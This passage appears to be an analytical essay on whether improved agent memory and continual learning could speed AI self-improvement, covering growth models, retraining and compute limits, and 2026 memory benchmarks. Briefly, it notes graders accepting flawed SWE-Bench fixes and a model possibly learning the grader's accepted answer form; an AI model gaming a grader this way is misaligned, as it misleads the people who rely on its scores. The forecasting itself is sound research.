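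Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, thinks research judgement is the ability that lags. AI has contributed a result as big as Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, before producing even a small new concept. Ruthenis takes this as a hint that models are bad at conceptually new work, and expects them to improve at it only as fast as labs can collect examples of good judgement from scientists. This would slow research that depends on new concepts. But much of AI research is testing variations on known ideas, and an agent might speed that up considerably without inventing new concepts.

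### A weakest-link calculation

A small calculation shows what these dependencies could do to the effect of better memory. Suppose a job needs five abilities: self-assessment, generalisation, a world model, research judgement and memory. Give each a rating between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the part of the job relying on it goes well. If every part has to go well, and the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the job is the product of the five. With memory at 0.2 and the others at 0.9:

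0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

If developers raise memory to 0.9 as well:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The agent now completes the job 4.5 times as often, which would look like a breakthrough to anyone using it. But even perfect memory would raise the completion rate only to 0.66, and any further gain would have to come from the other four abilities.

Now suppose the agent performs only as well as its weakest ability, and the four abilities other than memory are each at 0.5. Raising memory from 0.2 to 0.9 lifts the agent's performance only from 0.2 to 0.5, because the other abilities are the weakest once memory passes 0.5. The improvement in memory beyond that point, more than half of the total, has no effect.

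Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this kind of reasoning to the GPT-5 scores. Fourati objects to the simple average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, since it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The alternative is a family of averages in which a number *p* sets how far that is possible. For *n* abilities with scores *s*:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

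At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. Fourati simulated GPT-5 with a memory score of 30% instead of zero and found a disproportionately large gain under the stricter averages. The table shows this calculation using GPT-5's published scores and adds a case with perfect memory.

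| GPT-5's memory score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as published) | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% | 30% |

If the overall score is the geometric mean of the ability scores, nearly all the benefit of better memory comes from raising it from 0 to 30%. If the overall score is instead the lowest ability score, raising memory above 30% adds nothing, because GPT-5's speed score is no higher than 30%.

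So a forecast of what memory will do depends heavily on how abilities combine, and nobody has established this for AI agents. Fourati points to human psychology, where severe weakness in one ability tends to impair the others. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's combined score of 24%, taken across a range of values of *p*, is close to the roughly 18% that a version of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. The second point is weak because there is no reason for percentages on such different scales to match.

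These calculations also leave out time. They can show a one-time gain from memory, but not whether that gain would speed up later growth. And the scale ends at the level of an educated adult, so it can't represent superintelligence.

### Can one ability stand in for another?

Mowshowitz rejects the idea that every ability has to improve for AI to progress. He thinks developers can work around any single weakness by putting more effort into everything else. He imagines keeping one ingredient of GPT-3, such as its architecture, and applying modern methods and budgets to the rest. The result would presumably be far better than GPT-3.

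That is probably true, but it concerns the ingredients of training. Abilities may be harder to substitute for one another, though some cases allow it. An agent with poor judgement about chip code can try a thousand versions and keep the fastest. A long context window can replace memory for a job that fits inside it, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks everything could in principle go in the context window.

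Qu's experience suggests that these substitutes have limits. In his project CORAL, several agents did research together and shared what they found. Better notes and a better harness (the surrounding program that gives an agent its tools and working methods) helped a lot, but the agents gradually got stuck on longer tasks. Training the model on the agents' experience partly overcame this. Qu adds that a harness can tell an agent to plan before it starts, but the quality of the plan still depends on the model. He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much the notes and harness helped.

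Substitution also works best where an easy test can identify a good result. Making a thousand attempts doesn't help an agent that can't tell which was best. Self-assessment is therefore harder to replace than memory, which already has several partial substitutes.

### Practice on real problems

Even an agent with all these abilities would need something to practise on. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this need will prevent automated AI research from quickly producing a system that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at tests while its ability in the outside world falls behind.

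The argument starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. The internet has plenty of code, which is the actual work of programming, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed observes that Claude can write well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Training a model on descriptions and advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because many tasks have no examples to learn from.

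Reed has two objections to simulating the missing practice, which is the obvious solution. First, a laboratory can't check whether its simulation rewards the right thing. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a widely used test. Second, some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will prefer until they have a choice to make, so even a perfect simulator couldn't include those preferences.

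Sutton and Javed also doubt that simulation is enough. Their interviewer for Sequoia Capital pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they failed to match real roads. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators from experience, so that they could correct the errors themselves. To do this, an agent would need both a world model and continual learning, and it would still need experience on real roads.

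The AI companies are betting that Reed's starting point is wrong. According to *the next paradigm*, an essay on Patel's website, they hope that training in enough artificial environments will produce a general agent that can pick up new skills within a session. If placed in Texas politics in 1948, such an agent could advise on winning a Senate seat better than Lyndon Johnson. Reed sees little sign of this so far. He says developers of training environments still need about a week of an engineer's time to correct each failure they find in a model, although he admits that he may be underrating how well such training generalises.

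Reed also considers whether a laboratory could invent an excellent continual learning method and release agents that master everything soon after they leave the data centre. He doubts it, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method was best. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument. The human brain evolved long before there were spreadsheets or tax codes, yet people learn to use both. A learning method developed on programming, mathematics and games might transfer to other work in the same way.

 

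However well the agents learned, they would still have to spend time with customers and colleagues to find out what those people wanted, so that part of Reed's argument holds.

Reed's conclusion allows for fast progress in some fields. AI companies write a lot of software, so they can generate their own coding practice. They could also recreate other parts of the economy, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, but this would be slow and expensive. Reed approvingly cites Patel's idea of a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, but puts more weight on how long the learning would take.

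### Learning as a group

The reader who imagined tens of thousands of copies making up for slow learning also suggests a way around weak memory in individual agents. The reader's comment, which appears under *Thoughts on AI progress* and closely follows Kokotajlo's reasoning, treats the whole group of agents as a kind of company inside the AI company. By studying records of past work and talking to customers, the group might find that its members are bad at, say, negotiating with suppliers. It could then assign the equivalent of thousands of engineers to build practice environments for negotiation, train the model in them and release the new version. Every copy would then negotiate better, even though no single agent had remembered anything.

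Simple versions of group learning already exist. Javed says the company behind the coding tool Cursor collects data from many users and updates its autocomplete model in batches. He considers this an inefficient way to learn, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. Group learning therefore suits skills that many customers need, but not details that matter to only one company, such as the terms of its freight contract.

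If the reply is right, other abilities also matter more, because the group has to work out which skill is missing, build an environment that rewards the right behaviour, and check that the new model is better in practice. These tasks require self-assessment and research judgement, and a mistake would affect every copy at once. A takeoff could then begin without strong memory in any individual agent, but it would still need several abilities to work together.

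In the same comment, the reader responds to Patel, who finds it very implausible that automated researchers could discover how to learn like people when they lack a child's basic learning abilities. The reader argues that they would only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, agents that do nearly all the coding and help to interpret experiments might cut the last 5 to 15 of those years to between one and three. This assumes that coding and analysis are the slow part of the work. If the slow part is having the right idea, as Ruthenis suspects, agents would save much less time.

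### Which abilities have to come with memory?

Self-assessment and generalisation seem most likely to be needed from the start. An agent with a better memory may get worse if it can't assess its own work, and without generalisation it collects facts that seldom help it again. Neither ability has to be perfect, and memory could help first in work such as chip code, where results are quick and clear.

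Memory would probably help an agent build a good world model of a particular workplace, plan better over long periods, and handle recurring tasks more reliably. All of these abilities improve with experience when the feedback is good. Memory may also help with physical skill. Patel points out that people need very little training to operate today's robots by remote control, and concludes that robots mainly lack a system that learns as people do.

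Some of the abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile could lag without delaying a software-driven takeoff. An AI can do research without a sense of rhythm, and it can design a good experiment even if it reacts slowly to a flashing light. Sutton might disagree about perception and movement, since he wants a single system to cover everything from muscle control to abstract thought.

It is harder to say when research judgement would have to arrive. Patel's route through the wider economy could begin without much of it, while a takeoff driven by AI research needs it early. Better memory would help supply the judgement that self-improvement lacks if agents can acquire it by running experiments and remembering the results, but not if they can get it only from examples that human scientists provide.

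## What growth models say about a one-time gain in ability

Better memory would make agents more capable, but progress might then continue at its old rate from a higher level. Growth models, which economists developed to study technological progress, help to work out when a gain in ability would also speed up progress. Applied to AI, they describe a loop in which better software does more research, which improves the software further.

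### When the loop speeds up

In the simplest model, AI can already do every part of AI research, and the number of chips stays constant. When researchers find a way to run AI with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

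Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with small numbers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months there are two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, the doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in 1.5 months and the following one in a little over one. These shrinking intervals add up to eight months, so in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient eight months after the start.

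A single number, the returns to research or *r*, separates the two cases. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort, counting all the work since the field began. To double software once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it:

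time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At *r* = 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out, so growth is exponential. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 53 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 months |
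| 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | under 3 months |

An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion in this model, but progress can still be fast. At an *r* of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think that may be similar to today's yearly progress from software, new chips and extra spending combined, and it would come when AI could already do its own research.

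### How well do researchers know r?

Researchers can estimate *r* from the work of human scientists by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns seem strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

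For example, the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. That suggests an *r* of about 4, although Eth and Davidson put little trust in that estimate. They rely more on an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

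Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Measurements of training efficiency leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, and they miss much of the value of new capabilities. Correcting for each omission might double *r*, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. But researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments while all this progress happened, so Eth and Davidson cut the range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 30% less time. Whether there is an explosion depends on this final adjustment, which is a judgement with no direct measurement behind it.

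Later estimates have not removed the doubt. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives higher odds to the loops in which AI improves chip technology (65%) and increases chip production (80%), each on its own. Acceleration is even more likely if all three loops operate together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a value at which software has to double in efficiency about 8.5 times, to more than 350 times its starting level, before its growth rate rises tenfold.

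A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, objected that most of its inputs were close to guesses. The reader noted that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI labs. The criticism is fair, and it applies to much of this literature. The equations show which quantities matter, but we can't yet use them to tell whether the real *r* is above or below 1.

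### Where memory fits in the model

None of the equations above has a term for memory. The rest of this part is an original analysis that extends those equations with invented numbers.

First, memory might give each agent a one-time, lasting gain in research ability. Suppose agents already do all the research, the next doubling of software is eight months away, and better memory makes every agent four times as productive. That doubling now takes two months instead of eight. But new ideas are as hard to find as before, so the time each doubling takes is still the same multiple of the time the previous one took.

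At *r* = 0.8, the doublings take 2 months, then 2.4, then 2.8. After about 32 months the laboratory is back to one doubling every eight months. By then its software has improved 256-fold, compared with about 9-fold without the better memory. At *r* = 1.2, progress runs away to infinity after 18 months with the better memory, instead of after about six years. The same improvement in memory therefore brings forward an explosion at *r* = 1.2 but produces only a temporary burst at *r* = 0.8.

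This is already more than a plain one-time gain, because here the improved agents do the research. If memory only helped the invoice agent with invoices, software would keep improving at the old rate.

Memory could also raise *r*, provided that the agents' experience keeps making them better researchers. Suppose an agent's productivity rises with total research to the power *e*. The loop then behaves as if *r* had become:

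effective *r* = *r* / (1 − *e*)

If *r* is 0.8, an *e* of 0.2 raises the effective figure to exactly 1. An *e* of 0.2 means that each doubling of accumulated research makes every agent about 15% more productive. Slightly more than 15% per doubling would start an acceleration, which no one-time gain could do, however large. This acceleration requires memory in the strong sense and lessons that stay useful as the research moves on.

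The estimates of *r*, however, are based on the work of human scientists, who were learning on the job. Anyone who applies them to AI agents assumes that the agents will keep learning too, either during use or when developers train their successors. If agents learn less than people do, the real *r* will be lower than the estimates, and better memory might only raise it to the estimated level.

An article from Forethought on data bottlenecks describes how this could happen. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so AI will have to write it or become better at learning from a few examples. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax" and expects it to delay an intelligence explosion without preventing one.

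A reader's comment under the article goes further, suggesting that acceleration may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. Research judgement has to keep up with new findings, and an agent that needs millions of examples will always be behind. If so, *r* in the model would stay below 1 until agents could learn this efficiently, and might rise above 1 afterwards. This is the most plausible way for memory to trigger a software intelligence explosion, though it requires agents to learn efficiently as well as retain what they learn.

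The remaining possibilities are that memory shortens each trip round the loop or adds a new input, experience from deployment. Agents at work in the economy could gather knowledge that no laboratory has, and their earnings could pay for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the financial part. In its model, growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Agents that learned their jobs would strengthen the economic loop, so they could cause explosive growth even if *r* for software stayed the same. This would be Patel's broadly deployed explosion, and it would have to wait for customers, projects and new chips.

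### How long each round takes

The models so far assume that every improvement takes effect immediately. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test each new version. Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the length of each round of self-improvement, called the generation time, changes what the models predict.

In the usual equations, growth that keeps accelerating with *r* above 1 reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. (Ord uses *r* for a different quantity.) Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit would take effect first. The asymptote still matters because it represents the most explosive kind of growth.

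Ord argues against it by counting rounds. If every round takes at least a week, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is also finite, however large the gains become. An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. For that to happen, generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do this, since they never add up to more than two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly to produce an asymptote, because their total length grows without limit.

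If the rounds do get shorter fast enough, the gain in each can be small, as long as the gains keep adding up without limit. Ord illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, computers double in speed after two years. The AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

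Ord thinks generation times will stop shrinking well before they reach zero. Some improvement loops are very fast, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions in seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore thinks growth will probably start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens each generation, settle into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

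Shorter rounds can matter even when each achieves little. Suppose one laboratory doubles its AI's ability every six months, and another improves its AI by 5% every week:

2² = 4 times a year

1.05⁵² ≈ 12.6 times a year

The second laboratory is far ahead after a year, though each of its weekly improvements is small. Neither laboratory is accelerating. An agent that learned from each week's work could move a company from the first pattern to the second, but it would have to gain more than about 2.7% a week to outpace doubling every six months. Good memory would make this weekly learning possible, but it wouldn't guarantee that week 40 brought as much improvement as week 4.

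Ord also warns against reading too much into early measurements. Ability growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after wouldn't by itself lead to an asymptote, though many people would conclude that one was coming. Growth could also be unsafe without an asymptote. A steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year, which could be too fast for institutions to handle.

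### Would retraining hold everything up?

Training is the most obvious limit on generation time. Developers took about three months to train a leading model when Davidson wrote *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note he describes as rough.

He starts from a guess that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an *r* of 1.25. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers also have to halve the training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train faster instead of to build a smarter model. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling was enough, retraining would raise the number to two, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

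The delay is larger if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Davidson's spreadsheet models, in which software initially doubles in roughly a month, give these times until it reaches infinity:

| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
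| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that if training runs take about three months, an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. The calculation assumes that training runs keep getting shorter, but Ord expects them to reach a minimum length. If Ord is right, retraining would delay progress and also limit its eventual speed.

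Davidson's "no retraining" case applies to improvements that take effect immediately, such as better prompts and tools and perhaps some light additional training. With strong memory, many of an agent's own lessons could also take effect immediately, which might at best cut the 16 months in the middle row to 5. But memory can't give an agent a new architecture, so architectural discoveries would still have to wait for a training run.

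### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million of them sharing a fixed supply might spend most of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson think the researchers could reduce this problem. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and careful researchers waste fewer experiments. Small experiments can also help predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

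Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If it is above 1, enough extra research labour can make up for scarce computing. Below 1, additional researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more computing, so a software intelligence explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

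They collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity in two ways:

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace computing, so an explosion is possible |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10, in effect zero | Labour can't replace experiments, so an explosion is implausible |

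The results are opposite because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while leading models grew so large that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies bought far more computing per employee. If all computing counts equally, it looks as if they were substituting computing for workers, but if only near-frontier experiments count, they were buying what their research required.

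Both estimates are uncertain. They use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the other side of the dividing line.

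The dispute is about which experiments matter. If efficiency improves tenfold, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments on models as capable as its old best one. But its best model also improves, and each experiment on the new one takes as much computing power as an experiment on the old one did before. Computing power will therefore still limit laboratories unless lessons from small models continue to hold for large ones.

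Memory would help agents avoid repeating failed experiments, but once they stop repeating them, there is nothing more to save. The ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones is more promising, but a fixed level of that skill doesn't change the conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model. Agents would have to keep getting better at it, using ever smaller experiments relative to the frontier. As with *r*, a single improvement in memory matters less than whether agents keep learning.

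### Does friction stop the acceleration?

In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will help build better AI, but expects losses at every stage to keep this feedback loop from taking off. He predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, for three reasons.

The first is that agents are best at improving one measurable number, such as a model's error on a test set, while top researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging other skills. He remembers similar excitement about automated model design during his doctorate, but it never changed his job.

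His second reason is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher gets a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. Lambert refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest can't, then:

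speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

When *p* is 90%, ten agents make the work about 5 times as fast and a hundred make it about 9 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it 10 times as fast. Epoch AI likewise thinks limits on parallel work could delay a singularity. Lambert's third and smallest source of friction is organisational, since people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips.

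The best reply comes from Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, which deals with a different kind of friction but applies here too. Friction that is equally strong at every step slows progress but doesn't stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If everything takes 50% longer, the first step takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much shorter.

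This answers only part of Lambert's case, because he expects the losses to grow as companies use more agents and computing. Growing friction acts like a lower *r*. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the one before, so friction that added another 12% to the time with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. At *r* = 3, it would have to add almost 60%. The limit on parallel work is also less severe if agents can divide up tasks and check results themselves. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold only while people still do a tenth of the work, and the explosion models begin after that share has fallen to zero. Lambert doubts it will reach zero soon.

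The two sides also disagree about the order of events. Lambert worries that this kind of self-improvement won't deliver breakthroughs such as continual learning and world models, since it mostly refines existing methods. Forethought expects an explosion in AI research to come first and to produce a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, so strong memory would result from the takeoff rather than cause it. If a thousand people in each job then recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job within four months.

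## Experiments on memory and learning from experience

The growth models do not show how much agents learn from their work, but several research groups tested this in 2026. Most used agents with fixed weights, so anything an agent learned had to be kept in its context window or in files.

### How to measure learning

To test whether an agent learns from experience, researchers use the kind of comparison Lorica proposed, running the same agent with its memory intact and with a fresh start on each task. They need this comparison because an agent can score well without having learned anything, and its scores can rise just because the later tasks are easier.

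*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from experience with six series of tasks, which experts checked. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so remembering how the database works helps its score. Halfway through, the tables' names change, and an agent that relies on what it learned earlier makes mistakes. The other series involve software, radio signals, disease, sales forecasts and poker.

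Some agents have more room to improve than others, so the benchmark divides each gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (average score with memory − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

An agent that averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a normalised gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%.

The result also depends on how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task series in coding, online research and reasoning. One was designed so that solutions or evidence from earlier tasks would be useful later, and the other put tasks in a row without planning any such links. The unplanned series hardly separated good memory designs from bad ones, and memory often added little to performance on them. So a disappointing result may mean only that the earlier tasks contained nothing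 useful for the later ones.

In the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents work through 120 chains of five professional assignments, and must pass each assignment to reach the next. One chain starts with reviewing updates to a chip design and ends with writing a notice to customers about its faults. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the chains, even with feedback and a second try. The exam is a useful measure of how well agents handle long professional tasks, but its scores can't show how much experience helped the agents, because nobody ran the same systems with their memory wiped between chains.

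### Complete transcripts and edited notes

Asawa and colleagues tested several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole transcript of earlier tasks in the context window. Another has the model maintain its own notes. Two specialised systems, Mem0 and ACE, extract memories automatically or keep a growing playbook of lessons. These are some of the results:

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
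|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Complete transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence, but none of the specialised systems clearly beat the plain transcript, and the most expensive one did much worse. When editing memories, the models often made bad choices about what to discard. They also kept early beliefs after feedback had shown those beliefs to be wrong.

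Results differed greatly between tasks. With a complete transcript, Sonnet 4.6 learned quickly to predict sales and map radio channels, but improved very little in poker, software or the disease studies. Experts had confirmed that the disease studies contained patterns an agent could learn, but the agents seem to have followed misleading correlations instead, which is a failure of judgement more than of storage.

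Learning something new can also come at the expense of older lessons. Asawa and colleagues measured old and new learning separately by looking at moments when conditions changed, such as when the database tables got new names. On the first task after a change, an agent has had no feedback about the new conditions, so any gain must come from older lessons that still apply. Gains on the tasks after that mostly reflect new learning. Researchers call the ability to keep using old lessons stability and the ability to learn new ones plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 was most stable when it kept its own notes, but it adapted faster with the complete transcript. GPT-5.4 with a complete transcript adapted to new conditions but carried over almost nothing from before. The invoice agent would need both abilities, since it has to accept a new freight contract and keep catching duplicate bills.

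*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with longer series of 100 tasks each, in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Experience helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. In a further test with two models and three fields, agents scored 0.47 on average when they started afresh each time, and 0.57 both when they kept their earlier work and feedback in context and when they maintained a library of written skills. The library helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while keeping earlier work in context was often better for open-ended tasks.

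Some of this improvement may be shallow. On healthcare questions with short, fixed answers, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% correct. It may have learned some medicine, but a jump that large could also come from learning what form of answer the grader would accept.

### Newer models get more out of practice

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the best. Sonnet 4.6 still leads Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, with a gain of about 24%, and the other top systems also use models from April 2026 or earlier.

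In a more recent experiment, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, agents play an obscure board game about wilderness adventure that they are unlikely to have met in training. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 possible objectives. An agent plays ten times, taking notes as it goes, and only the better of its last two attempts counts. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with that of an agent that gets only two playthroughs and has to do its best immediately.

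In July 2026 the difference between results with and without practice was about zero or negative, so the models had learned nothing useful from eight rounds of it. By October, Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The agents still relied on notes and summaries, and the improvement came mainly from the models getting better at using them. This supports the view that memory will improve along with general ability, without a separate breakthrough.

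The gains may not continue with more practice. Until September, Epoch AI also gave some agents 18 playthroughs, and the extra ones made little difference. Epoch AI hired Generality Labs to audit the test, and the auditors found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors thought a better set-up might bring out more learning. Epoch AI declined to force agents to reorganise their notes, because it wants to know whether they will do so without help.

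A high score in the game can also come from one trick rather than general skill. GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models partly because it found a card that avoids much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used it too. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure general skill at the game. In a real job, though, an employer might want the model to find such a trick.

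### Do lessons spread to other tasks?

A takeoff driven by memory would require lessons from one job to help with others. In one common approach, the agent judges each attempt, writes a short strategy based on what worked or failed, and looks up relevant strategies before the next task. These strategies take up much less room than a transcript. But the agent may misjudge its own attempts and save bad advice, and even correct advice can do harm when applied to the wrong task.

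*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm in an agent that repaired code. When the agent used one memory for every type of repair, advice from one type interfered with others. When it stored skills separately for each type, its average score was 0.063 higher than with the shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed. Learning with a shared memory was therefore slightly worse than not learning. Cheng and colleagues also tested each proposed skill before the agent could store it, and saw no harmful skill get through. Such tests are easy to build for code, but few other jobs have an equivalent.

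AgentCL supports the same conclusion. Shu and colleagues' memory system filtered out unreliable experiences, but on new tasks outside the practised series the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. Keeping separate memories for different kinds of work reduces the interference, but it also prevents agents from using a lesson from one kind of work in another. Even with a larger memory, the agent still has to work out how widely each lesson applies.

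### Does memory speed up AI research?

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on small machine-learning problems. Agents worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, usually with 30 minutes for each. An agent could run experiments and submit any number of solutions, but had to choose one as its final answer. One copy of the agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh.

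The researchers measured the quality of the final answer and how early good answers appeared. For the second measure, they averaged the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes, counting it as zero until the first working solution. The table shows how many points memory added on a 100-point scale.

| Model | How early good answers appeared | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
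| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory gave every agent a faster start, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better answers. A quarter of the way to the deadline, agents with memory led those without memory by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

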